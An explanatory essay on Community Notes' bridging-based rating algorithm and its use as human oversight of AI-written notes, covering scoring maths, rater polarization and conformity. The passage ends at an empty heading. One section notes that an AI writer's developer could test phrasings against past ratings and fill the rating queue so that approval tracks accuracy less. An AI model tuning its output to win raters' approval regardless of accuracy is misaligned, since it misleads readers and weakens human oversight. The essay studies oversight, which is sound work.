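# Bridging-based rating as a way to oversee what AI systems claim

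## What bridging-based rating is and why it is proposed for overseeing AI

Bridging-based rating is a method of publishing a text only when raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The largest system of this kind is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short, sourced corrections to misleading posts, called notes, and rate one another's. Since September 2025 AI systems have also written notes, but only people rate them. Ordinary people are therefore already accepting or rejecting machine-written claims on a large scale, and Community Notes could be a model for supervising AI systems that write more than anyone can check.

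### From a misleading post to a verdict

A post on X claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy, the former First Lady, had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. No credible evidence supports the claim, and a contributor proposed a note refuting it the same day. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that within about three hours the note had won enough approval to appear under the post for every reader. An account called Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful, and after roughly a day the note stopped appearing under the post.

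Contributors, people who have signed up for the programme, write every note, and at first only other contributors can see it (Mohammadi et al., 2026). They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can pick a reason from a menu, such as "Incorrect information". Open-source software then combines these ratings with the raters' past behaviour to give the note a helpfulness score. This score is roughly the support that remains after the software allows for how generous each rater is and which side the rater usually takes.

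Each note gets one of three statuses based on its score. A note with a high score becomes Currently Rated Helpful and is published, meaning X shows it to all users under the post. A note with a low score becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful and stays out of public view. All other notes, including every new one, have the status Needs More Ratings, meaning raters have not reached a verdict. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from X's own team, puts the effective minimum at about ten ratings for a Helpful verdict and five for a Not Helpful one.

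Needs More Ratings is by far the most common status. It covered 88% of all notes in October 2026, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings, but the status also covers notes that many people have rated without agreeing. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary that month, the Associated Press's automated feed added the votes for one group of candidates sixty seconds before those for the group that included Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative challenger. Posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had contained none for Pratt, but across the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival.

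In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes refuted it. X published none of them, although most had plenty of ratings, and NoteTracker, a public dashboard, classed nearly all of them as lacking consensus. Raters did reject a note whose only argument was that Grok, X's chatbot, had called the post correct.

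The word "Currently" in the other two statuses means that they can change. The software keeps recalculating as ratings arrive, so a published note can disappear and come back. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes from December 2022 to the middle of 2024. X published 10.0% of them at some point, and 30.2% of those later lost their Helpful status, as the Kennedy note did.

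Raters determine only what X displays under a post, so an unpublished note can still spread beyond contributors. One proposed note wrongly stated that an MSNBC clip of crowds in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved it, but the Columbia Journalism Review reports that screenshots of it spread and that Senator Ted Cruz based a tweet on them.

### Why a majority is not enough

Community Notes began as Birdwatch, a pilot that Twitter opened to 500 people in the United States in January 2021. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built it, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues date the idea to the end of 2019. At that time, platforms relied on their own moderators or professional media organisations to judge whether posts were misleading. Keith Coleman, who leads the product, says this approach often took days, covered only a small share of posts, and gave technology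 or media companies a deciding role that many users did not want them to have. He saw the last problem as the most important because a label is unlikely to inform readers who think it is biased.

A crowd is faster and larger, but its ratings still have to be combined into a decision. Birdwatch at first used a supermajority rule, under which a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. Suppose that 100 people rate two notes, and that 90 of them belong to a camp that usually rates alike while the other 10 usually disagree with it. The first note favors the larger camp. All 90 rate it helpful and all 10 rate it unhelpful, so it passes with 90%. The second note is plainer, and 70 of the 90 and 8 of the 10 rate it helpful. It fails with 78%, although about four in five people on each side found it helpful.

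A bridging rule favours the plainer note because it discounts approval that a rater's usual side already explains and gives credit for approval across sides. The software infers the main line of disagreement from how each rater has rated past notes, without data on which party anyone supports. Polis, an earlier tool for public consultation, also looked for agreement across opinion groups, but it first sorted people into separate clusters, whereas the Birdwatch model places raters along a continuous scale. Bridging also makes cheating harder, because a group that recruits a thousand like-minded raters adds support from only one side.

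The evidence that bridging works better than a supermajority rule comes mainly from the people who built it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports a December 2021 experiment in which Twitter users saw misleading tweets with or without notes. Notes selected by the supermajority rule made users 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, while notes selected by the bridging model made them 41% less likely. The bridging model's notes also scored higher for helpfulness than the baseline methods' notes, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

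The 41% probably overstates the method's effect. The team used this survey, which covered only 38 notes, to choose among several candidate algorithms, and an algorithm chosen this way tends to do better in that survey than it would in a new one. In a new survey in April 2022, the chosen algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the surveys used different notes, but the advantage over a simple vote may well be smaller than the first survey suggests.

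Jay Baxter, the engineer who led the work on the algorithm, argues that people who disagree about most things tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. Coleman adds that a correct note which one side would dismiss as biased might do harm by lowering trust in all the others. DiResta supports the programme but concludes from Los Angeles that, for a given claim, the system determines only "whether people who disagree about it can agree on a note", not whether the claim is true. The two positions are partly compatible. Opponents may rarely agree on an inaccurate note but often fail to agree on an accurate one, in which case the published notes would be reliable but many accurate notes would go unpublished.

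Twitter (now X) extended Birdwatch to all US users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December, and renamed it Community Notes. Other platforms then copied the design. YouTube began testing notes on videos in 2024, and TikTok announced a version called Footnotes in 2025. Meta's *Community Notes* now covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States, where the company has ended its third-party fact-checking programme, and Meta has begun tests in sixteen Latin American countries. Meta's rules differ from X's in some details. Raters can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful", a rater's judgments count only after ten ratings, and a published note's status locks after two weeks. As on X, the central condition is that people who have disagreed in the past must agree that the note helps.

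### The problem of checking what AI systems write

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose output is too plentiful or too difficult to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions that stress different parts of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) described supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

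Suppose a doctor asks an AI system to summarise what 400 studies have found about a drug, and gets the summary in ten minutes. To check it fully, the doctor would have to spend months reading the studies. The doctor could read ten of them, but if the conclusion rests on a statistical method the doctor never learned, even a careful reading may miss an error. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same two situations in which human supervision fails: the system works faster than a person can review, or it works outside the reviewer's expertise.

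Most proposed remedies use more AI. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and critique, in which a model learns to point out faults in another model's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) even defines the field by techniques through which less capable systems oversee more capable ones. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. The latter also reports no known published work on how people themselves could oversee AI output in bulk, such as the programs and experiments that automated research produces.

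Community Notes is not much like automated research, but it does apply human judgment to large amounts of AI output. Many raters each do a little work, and software combines their ratings into one verdict, which helps with volume. It is less clear that this helps with difficult claims, because if none of the raters have the doctor's missing statistics, combining their ratings won't supply them.

### People and AI systems write, people rate

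In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue that large language models can draft notes without undermining the system's legitimacy, as long as a diverse group of people still decides which notes are approved. X put this division of labour into practice that September. Three of the paper's nine authors work on Community Notes at X, so it is partly a statement of the company's plans. Writing a note involves picking a post, researching the claim, weighing the sources and drafting a neutral summary. Language models can increasingly do all of this, faster than volunteers and for far more posts. Li and colleagues think people can still trust these notes because trust comes from the people who evaluate a note, not from whoever drafted it.

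In the design by Li and colleagues, notes by people and notes by AI systems enter a single pool, where the same raters and bridging algorithm evaluate them. Human writers still have a role where models are weak, such as on breaking news, niche subjects and topics the AI writers overlook. Developers also receive the ratings and can use them to train better AI writers, which Li and colleagues acknowledge brings risks.

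*World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young's account of the first AI-written note to be approved, describes a small example of this arrangement. When enough users request a note on a post, Young's program sends the post to a model that searches the web. Another model drafts a note from the results, checks that the linked page supports it, and discards drafts that respond to sarcasm or correct something trivial. Drafts that pass these checks can go to X, where people decide whether to approve them.

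Li and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" only for AI tools that would help raters examine a note. Treating the rating crowd itself as a form of oversight goes further than they do, though they come close to this view when they describe Community Notes as a possible foundation for aligning AI with many viewpoints at once.

Birdwatch's history gives some support to the central premise that trust in a note does not depend on who drafted it. The pilot at first displayed writers' names because the team thought readers would want to know who stood behind a note. Contributors did not want their names on a correction to a president's tweet, so the team made notes anonymous. Coleman came to think that a note works better when it rests only on its text and sources.

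Anonymity hides which person wrote a note, however, and does little to address one organisation writing most of the notes. In September 2026, six accounts that run the Community Writer, an AI writer built by X's team, produced 55% of notes with Helpful status. DiResta concludes that X has taken back much of the power the programme was meant to give away. Miller and colleagues answer that users' requests and questions determine which posts AI writers see, and that 30% of posts with a published note had no AI-proposed note.

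Raters can block a note, but they cannot approve one that nobody has drafted, and they see only a fraction of what AI drafts. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. AI models, some trained on past ratings, screened out about five in six before any rater saw them. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer submitted notes roughly 40,000 times, and about 3,600 of those submissions received Helpful status.

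Whether the design can supervise machine-written text depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the score is sound even when only people write the notes. A sound score would pick out accurate notes and miss few of them, even when raters are divided, scarce or dishonest. The Los Angeles notes would have raised doubts about this even if no AI system had ever written a note.

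A score that works for notes by human writers might fail once AI systems also write them. X's team developed its formula on notes from a few thousand volunteers, who could not test thousands of phrasings against past ratings. The developer of an AI writer can run such tests and can also fill the rating queue with the AI's notes. Approval might then become a weaker sign of accuracy even if the formula stays the same.

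Success on X would also not show whether bridging-based rating can judge the claims of AI systems in general. A note on X is short and public, concerns one post, and includes a link that raters can open. Raters usually have opinions about the subject, which the method needs because it works by comparing people who differ. A private chatbot answer has no group of people to rate it, and ten thousand lines of code divide people by whether they can read them rather than by opinion.

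## Turning ratings into a verdict

The helpfulness score is one term in a statistical model that predicts how each rater will rate each note. The model counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful rating as 0.5 and a not helpful rating as 0. For a rater u and a note n, the formula is:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is a baseline that applies to every rating. It is higher when raters in general mark more notes helpful.
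- i_u is the rater's intercept, or generosity. It is positive for someone who approves most notes and negative for a harsh rater.
- i_n is the note's intercept, which is the helpfulness score.
- f_u is the rater factor and f_n is the note factor. They place the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement, with zero in the middle.

Multiplying the two factors gives the effect of viewpoint. If a rater is at +0.6 and a note is at +0.5, the product adds 0.3 to the prediction. For a rater at −0.6, it subtracts 0.3. If the note is at zero, the rater's viewpoint makes no difference.

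Statisticians call this kind of model matrix factorization, because it approximates a large table (a matrix) of raters and notes by multiplying a few numbers for each rater and each note. Online shops use similar models to recommend products to individual customers. Wojcik and colleagues didn't need personal recommendations, so they used only i_n, which is the same for every rater, as the note's score.

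### Learning where raters stand

Almost all of the table is empty. A typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of the notes, according to Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. The software has to estimate every number in the formula from the ratings that do exist. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, puts the total at about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, which means about nine million numbers to estimate. X repeats the calculation every hour, looking for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

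sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + sum of i_u² + sum of i_n²) + 0.03 × (sum of f_u² + sum of f_n²)

The squared differences measure how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other terms are penalties that grow as the model's adjustable numbers move away from zero. Without them, a model with nine million such numbers would fit much of the noise in the data. The penalties also hold down the score of a note that has few ratings. The penalty on the intercepts, 0.15, is five times the penalty on the factors, 0.03, which is much of the reason a note needs support from raters with different viewpoints to score well.

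Past ratings can reveal a rater's side. Suppose Ana and Ben usually approve the same notes, while Carl usually rejects those notes and approves others. Differences in generosity can't explain this pattern, because all three may approve the same number of notes. The software's prediction errors shrink if it gives Ana and Ben positive factors, Carl a negative factor, and each note a factor with the same sign as those of the people who approved it. When the software adjusts the factors for all raters at once, they end up reflecting whichever division best summarises the raters' disagreements.

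The resulting line has no labels. Goyal and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of every factor leaves every product, and so every prediction, unchanged. So a positive factor can't be read as "left" or "right" until someone compares the factors with outside information.

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fitted the Community Notes model to 133 million ratings and separately estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament those accounts followed. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative factors, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had positive ones. The factors also matched the main political divide in each of the 13 countries studied.

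The match is unsurprising, because 77% of the ratings were for notes on political posts. If people mostly rated notes about medicine or software, the main line of disagreement might have little to do with party. The model allows only one such line. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second, the typical prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073.

A new rater has no rating history, so the model can't yet estimate their position. The penalty keeps the rater's factor near zero, which means the model treats them as neutral until enough ratings accumulate. Goyal and colleagues consider this sensible because a guess based on two or three ratings would be mostly noise, but they count it as a weakness that the newcomer may be a committed partisan.

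### Scoring one note

A rater's generosity and factor depend on their whole rating history, so one more note barely changes them. It is therefore reasonable to hold them fixed while scoring a note. X runs the calculation as two separate programs, named prescoring and final scoring in its *Open-source code*.

With the rater values fixed, one can subtract μ + i_u from each rating. According to the formula, the remainder should be about i_n + f_n·f_u, which is the equation of a straight line. Each rating is then a point on a graph, with the rater's factor f_u on the horizontal axis and the remainder on the vertical axis. Fitting the note means finding the line closest to these points. The line's slope is the note factor f_n, and its height at zero is the helpfulness score i_n. The score is therefore an estimate of how far above the baseline a rater with no leaning would rate the note.

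Suppose that ten people rate each of two notes, that μ + i_u is 0.2 for all of them, and that each rater is at either +0.6 or −0.6. Eight people on the plus side rate note A helpful, and two on the minus side rate it not helpful. Note B gets five helpful ratings from the plus side, and three helpful and two not helpful ratings from the minus side. Both notes are 80% helpful. Leaving out the penalties, the best line for each note runs through the average remainder on each side:

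| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the plus side | 8 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Helpful ratings from the minus side | 0 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Average remainder at +0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average remainder at −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Slope of the line (note factor) | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Height at zero (helpfulness score) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Zero lies halfway between the two groups, so the score is the midpoint of their averages. Note A scores 0.30, halfway between 0.8 and −0.2, and note B scores 0.60, halfway between 0.8 and 0.4. If 800 people on the plus side had approved note A instead of eight, their average would still be 0.8 and the score would still be 0.30, because only approval from the minus side could raise it.

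Goyal and colleagues describe the same calculation as an average of the ratings after removing generosity and viewpoint. For note A, viewpoint accounts for +0.5 on the plus side (0.83 × 0.6) and −0.5 on the minus side. Removing it turns both 0.8 and −0.2 into 0.3. The software has to estimate the slope and the height together, because the amount to remove depends on the slope. Apart from this correction, each rating counts equally, whether the rater checked the source or only glanced at the note.

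The line also helps explain why an additional helpful rating can lower a note's score, an odd effect that Laprevotte points out. Suppose an eleventh person, also at +0.6, rates note B helpful, but approves so many notes that μ + i_u is 0.5 instead of 0.2. The remainder is then 0.5, well below the line's value of 0.8 at that position. The plus side's average falls to 0.75, and the score falls from 0.60 to 0.575. Approval from a generous rater on the note's own side is weak evidence in the note's favor, but few raters would expect it to lower the score.

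### Why the intercept penalty is heavier

Note A had two ratings from the minus side. Suppose another note has none, but many people at +0.6 rate it helpful. All the points lie at the same place, at a height of 0.8 above +0.6, so any line through that place fits them equally well. A flat line would mean that everyone likes the note, and a steep one would mean that only the plus side does. The ratings can't show which is true, so the slope depends on the penalties.

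If the two penalties were equal, the line with the lowest total penalty would have a height of 0.59 at zero and a slope of 0.35. X publishes notes with scores of 0.40 or more, so this note could appear under the post even though only one side had rated it. When the penalty on height is five times as large, the best line's height falls to 0.29 and its slope rises to 0.86. In effect, the larger penalty means that one-sided support is treated as a reflection of viewpoint until ratings from the other side show otherwise.

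Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they would rather miss a good note than publish a bad one, which could damage the programme's reputation. As a result, notes that the other side would have approved but has not yet rated can go unpublished.

The five-to-one ratio therefore reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse, and it affects the overall pattern of scores. On a graph of score against factor, the pilot's notes formed a diamond, with the highest and lowest scores near the middle of the line of disagreement. Baxter, interviewed with colleagues, said that the algorithm imposes this shape and that different penalties might produce a star or a curved diamond. Baxter still expected that under any similar method, most notes would lack agreement across sides.

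### From score to status

To publish a note, X's main model requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Note B meets both conditions in the example without penalties, and note A meets neither. (On X, ten ratings would not be enough for note B, because the penalty would hold its score below 0.40.)

The limit on the factor matters when one side is enthusiastic and the other is lukewarm. If everyone at +0.6 and 30% of those at −0.6 found a note helpful, its score would be 0.45, high enough to pass. But its factor would be 0.58, over the limit, so X would not publish it.

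The pilot required a score of −0.08 or lower for a Not Helpful verdict. In February 2025 X added a more direct rule, which Community Notes (2025) describes in a documentation update. A note now also becomes Not Helpful if at least three raters on each side have rated it, the average rating is 0.4 or lower on both sides, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or lower.

A note that meets the conditions on score and factor must still pass several other checks. Helpful ratings must outnumber not helpful ones by a minimum margin. If enough raters pick the same negative reason from the menu, the required score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, according to *Community Notes by X*, an independent explanation of the algorithm. X applies a separate check to the reason "Incorrect". When it is unexpectedly common among raters who would seldom choose it for such a note, X raises the required score or blocks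 the note.

Other checks test how much a score depends on a few ratings. The software repeats the calculation with invented raters who give extreme ratings, and it appears to use the lowest resulting score when deciding whether to publish a note. X also looks for groups of accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said such ratings do not help a note reach Helpful status.

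The software also filters raters. It fits the model once, gives the notes provisional statuses, and compares each rater's earlier ratings with those statuses. It then fits the model again without raters who agreed with fewer than 66% of the statuses, a threshold that the Community Notes documentation on contributor scores also gives. Only ratings made before a note received its status count, so raters cannot pass by copying known results. In the pilot, this filter and a similar one for people who had written poorly rated notes together removed about half of all raters.

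*Community Notes by X* objects that the filter requires people both to give their own opinion and to predict what the group will decide. Someone who gives honest but unusual ratings can lose influence. This is a serious objection to a system meant to draw on diverse judgment, but the filter does not simply reward loyalty to the larger side, because a Helpful verdict requires support from both sides.

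X runs several versions of the model on different ratings. Core covers regions where the programme is well established, Expansion covers newer ones, and topic models use only the notes on one subject. The topic models skip the rater filter because it would leave them with too few ratings. In November 2025 X added the Gaussian scorer, a separate model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after Core has scored them first. Once a note passes, X usually holds it for 30 to 60 minutes before showing it to the public. X locks a note's status two weeks after it is created.

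The basic formula explains most, but not all, of X's decisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used their estimated scores to predict which notes X had published. If one picks a published note and an unpublished one at random, the published note has the higher score about 92% of the time. Laprevotte found a looser match in more recent data. In an approximate reconstruction of Core, only 59.2% of the notes that X had published met the conditions on both score and factor. Among notes that Core itself had published, 77.8% met those conditions, so some of the mismatch comes from the reconstruction and some from X's other models. An outsider who wants to know why a particular note appeared needs to run the full software, which X makes public along with the ratings.

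### Volunteered and requested ratings

Most ratings come from volunteers who came across a note while using X. In the pilot, people who followed an account were significantly more likely to rate notes on its posts. Laprevotte says that volunteers on X today rate notes on posts their feeds have shown them, so they probably already have opinions about the subject.

The model can correct for having more raters on one side, as the example of 800 approvals showed. It corrects much less well when the raters on one side are not typical of that side. Suppose that 80% of all minus-side raters would find note B helpful, which would give it a score of 0.70. Fans of the person who wrote the post are more likely to see the note and to dislike it, so only three of the five volunteers approve, and the score is 0.60. The model can't distinguish the fans from the other minus-side raters by their factors,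 because they all have a factor of −0.6.

Population-sampled ratings are meant to reduce this problem. X occasionally shows people notes at random, asks for a rating, and labels the results in its public data. Because these raters did not choose the note and may have no interest in the account it corrects, their answers better reflect what raters as a whole think. However, these raters may know less about the subject than a volunteer who follows it closely.

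Laprevotte used these ratings to grade notes created between November 2025 and August 2026. For notes that X had published, about 91% of the population-sampled ratings were "helpful", excluding those that were "somewhat helpful". This suggests that volunteers are not approving notes that other raters dislike. But X also uses population-sampled ratings in its own scoring, which weakens this evidence because notes that random raters disliked would have been less likely to be published.

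Few unpublished notes have enough population-sampled ratings for a similar check. Laprevotte looked at 11,498 notes that X had not published but that an alternative rule would have, and only 635 had the three such ratings that the analysis required. For the rest, the volunteers' ratings are nearly the only evidence.

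## Handling raters who are politically divided

Volunteers choose which notes to rate, and politics influences both that choice and their ratings. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied this during the US pilot. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, the study found that contributors' politics strongly predicted their ratings, and that contributors preferred to challenge posts by people they disagreed with. In later US data, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that raters on one side tended to approve notes on posts by left-leaning accounts and reject notes on posts by right-leaning ones, while raters on the other side did the reverse.

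Partisan motives can still lead to good corrections. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that pilot contributors had flagged as misleading, and that at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag for 86% of them. Martel calls partisanship "a good incentive for people to fact-check content". But agreement from a single fact-checker is a lenient test, and it applies to which posts partisans flag, not how fairly they rate notes. A bridging rule has to remove the partisan part of those ratings and keep the part that reflects the note's quality.

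### Testing the model on simulated raters

X's data can't show how many good notes the model misses, because nobody knows the true quality of every note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the whole system in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They assigned each note a true helpfulness and factor, and each rater a true generosity and factor, then generated ratings from X's own formula with some randomness added.

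Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. That is about 92 ratings per note, but less than 1% of all the ratings these people could have given. As on X, some notes got far more ratings than others, and about 60% of ratings were helpful. Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the true values. They counted a note as helpful if its true values met X's conditions on score and factor. They then measured two kinds of error:

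- The suppression rate is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm leaves unpublished.
- The pollution rate is the share of published notes that are unhelpful.

When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm's suppression was only 1.3% and its pollution was 7%. With realistically sparse ratings, suppression was above 40% in most conditions and 30–40% in the mildest, which had no polarization and only small differences in generosity. Sparse ratings probably explain much of this gap, but they may not explain all of it, because the notes in the larger simulations also varied twice as much in helpfulness.

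Although all of these raters were honest, suppression rose above 80% when they differed widely in generosity, probably because someone who approves almost everything, or almost nothing, provides little information about any one note. Both kinds of error increased when raters mostly rated notes from their own side and decreased when they mostly rated notes from the other side, though suppression remained high even then.

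Pollution, the share of published notes that are unhelpful, came close to 80% when the notes themselves were highly polarized, even though the algorithm rarely published more than 20% of the unhelpful notes. When few notes are helpful, even a modest error rate can result in more unhelpful notes being published than helpful ones. Suppose that only 500 of 10,000 polarized notes are helpful, and that the algorithm publishes half of those and 10% of the rest. It then publishes 250 helpful notes and 950 unhelpful ones, so pollution is 79%.

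Polarized raters reduced pollution, probably because their ratings make slanted notes easier to detect. For example, a note with a factor of 0.7 is too one-sided to publish. For raters at +0.1 and −0.1, viewpoint changes the predicted rating by only 0.07 in either direction, so both groups may approve the note and leave the software no evidence of a slant. For raters at +1 and −1, viewpoint changes it by 0.7, and the raters at −1 will probably reject the note. A bridging system therefore benefits from raters who disagree strongly, provided that both sides rate the same notes.

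In these error rates, "unhelpful" notes include accurate ones that appeal too much to one side. Many of the errors were also near misses. In the mildest condition, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication. Some of the pollution may come from a mismatch of scale. Doubling every rater factor and halving every note factor leaves all predictions unchanged, so a note with a true factor of 0.8 could be estimated at 0.4 and fall within X's limit of 0.5, even if the model predicts its ratings correctly.

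The simulations also don't show how often X makes these errors. The real mix of ratings determines the average generosity and helpfulness fairly well but is compatible with almost any amount of polarization. Pollution near 80% would be hard to reconcile with Laprevotte's finding that about 91% of population-sampled ratings for published notes were "helpful". High suppression is more plausible, because the simulated raters behaved as the model assumes and real raters may fit it less well. Some may also reject good notes on purpose, which did much more damage in the same simulations.

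### A second line of disagreement

Truong and colleagues gave their raters only one dimension of disagreement, as X's model does. Real raters can share a party and still disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. If two such people both approve a note, they have bridged a real disagreement, but the model may place them at the same point and give their agreement little weight.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two factors instead of one. The main axis was again roughly left against right. On the second axis, notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine were furthest from the middle, while notes about immigration, the most politically divisive topic, were near it. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this axis as trust in institutions.

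A model with more axes always fits the data it was trained on better, so they tested the models on held-back ratings from a smaller July 2026 data release. The typical prediction error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. Across all notes, the second axis helps a little and a third adds almost nothing.

The gain was much larger on some topics. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, and then predicted how the same people rated COVID notes. One axis reduced the error from 0.384 to 0.335, and adding the second reduced it to 0.271. For Ukraine, the error fell from 0.383 to 0.352 and then to 0.282. When they shuffled the second-axis positions among raters, the extra gain disappeared. So the second axis seems to capture a lasting difference between people that carries across topics.

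It is less certain that this difference reflects trust in institutions, because nobody surveyed the raters and the second axis in the COVID and Ukraine test correlated only weakly with the one in the main analysis (0.26). Part of the difference may also reflect region or language.

To see what a single axis misses, Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle of the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. Adding a second axis to X's model would not get the unpublished notes published under the current rule, because their helpfulness scores are low in both the one-axis and two-axis versions.

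A one-axis model does not show why a note scored low. Suppose everyone finds one note mediocre. People who trust health agencies like a second note, and people who distrust them reject it. A one-axis model can give both notes similar scores and factors. A two-axis model can tell them apart, but someone still has to decide what to do with the second note. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule and would leave even more notes unpublished. Requiring agreement across either axis would be looser, and a vaccine note could appear even if most people who distrust health agencies had rejected it.

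X says it keeps one axis to avoid overfitting, where the model would learn noise from raters with short histories. It expects to add axes as its data grow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's findings also support the simpler model, since its one axis already follows the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. In Japan and Brazil, that axis also partly reflects attitudes towards elites, so it may already capture some of what a second axis would measure.

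The tests on held-back ratings weaken the overfitting argument against a second axis, at least for raters with long histories. The better reason to wait is that nobody has shown which two-axis publication rule would select better notes. Until then, a second axis could still help diagnose low scores by showing whether a note is generally unpopular or divides people on something other than party.

### Raters who anticipate the verdict

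However many axes it has, the model treats ratings as people's own opinions. But X gives contributors who want to write notes a reason to rate by guessing each note's final status instead. Since September 2022, each contributor has had a Rating Impact score, which rises when their ratings match that status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

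*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the main axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained there moved closer to the middle on average, although the margins of error overlap. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of ratings that raters on the smaller side gave to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

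Before the change, about 6% of posts with notes got a Helpful first note, whether or not the topic was controversial. Afterwards, this share rose to 13% on controversial topics and 20% on others. Alimohammadi and colleagues think this fits a shift towards safer notes, whose verdicts raters can more easily predict.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of Rating Impact, because Twitter also extended the programme to all US users that October and relaxed the requirements for Helpful status at around the same time. Looser requirements could have helped uncontroversial notes most even if nobody rated differently. An influx of new raters can't explain the falling correlation for the same 1,202 people, but a change in the notes those people saw could.

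An earlier change makes the interpretation even harder. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) studied the switch from the supermajority rule to bridging on 28 February 2022. A banner announced the switch to contributors. Over the next seven months, raters and notes formed less distinct camps. Contributors also split less cleanly into two opposing groups, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Most of this happened before Rating Impact existed, so that score can't have started the movement towards the middle.

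Bertani and colleagues suggest that bridging encouraged people to judge notes across party lines. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret a similar shift as people hiding their disagreement. Factors alone can't show which interpretation is right, because a rater who has become fairer can have the same rating record as one who has become more timid. Independent judgments of the notes could help, but the available ones are inconclusive. Ten evaluators gave an average score of 28.8 to 80 notes from after the switch to bridging and 15.5 to 80 notes from before it, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

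Alimohammadi and colleagues also show mathematically why conformity would matter. In their model, a rater's submitted rating is a mixture:

submitted rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, measures how independent a rater is of the verdict they expect. Suppose a rater would privately give a note 0.2 but expects a verdict of 0.8. The submitted rating is 0.35 if ρ is 0.75, and 0.5 if ρ is 0.5. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that ρ is lower for controversial notes, where a wrong guess seems to have worse consequences. The helpfulness score then partly measures the verdict raters expected. Adding more raters can't correct this, because they also adjust to the expected verdict.

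One proposed remedy weights raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the outcome. The software first fits the usual model and measures how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions. It then fits the model again, dividing the weight of each rating by the rater's average squared error. Someone who is typically off by 0.2 gets four times the weight of someone who is typically off by 0.4. A person who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep full influence, because the model learns to predict that disagreement.

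On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. But predictable raters are not necessarily careful. Someone who always follows the party line is easy to predict, so they would get more weight than someone who checks every source and sometimes gives ratings the model didn't predict. The model would still attribute much of the party-line rating to viewpoint, which limits the damage. Alimohammadi and colleagues also leave open whether the new weights would make people rate more honestly, and their proof that the weighting is optimal assumes that people already rate honestly.

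### The topics that end without a verdict

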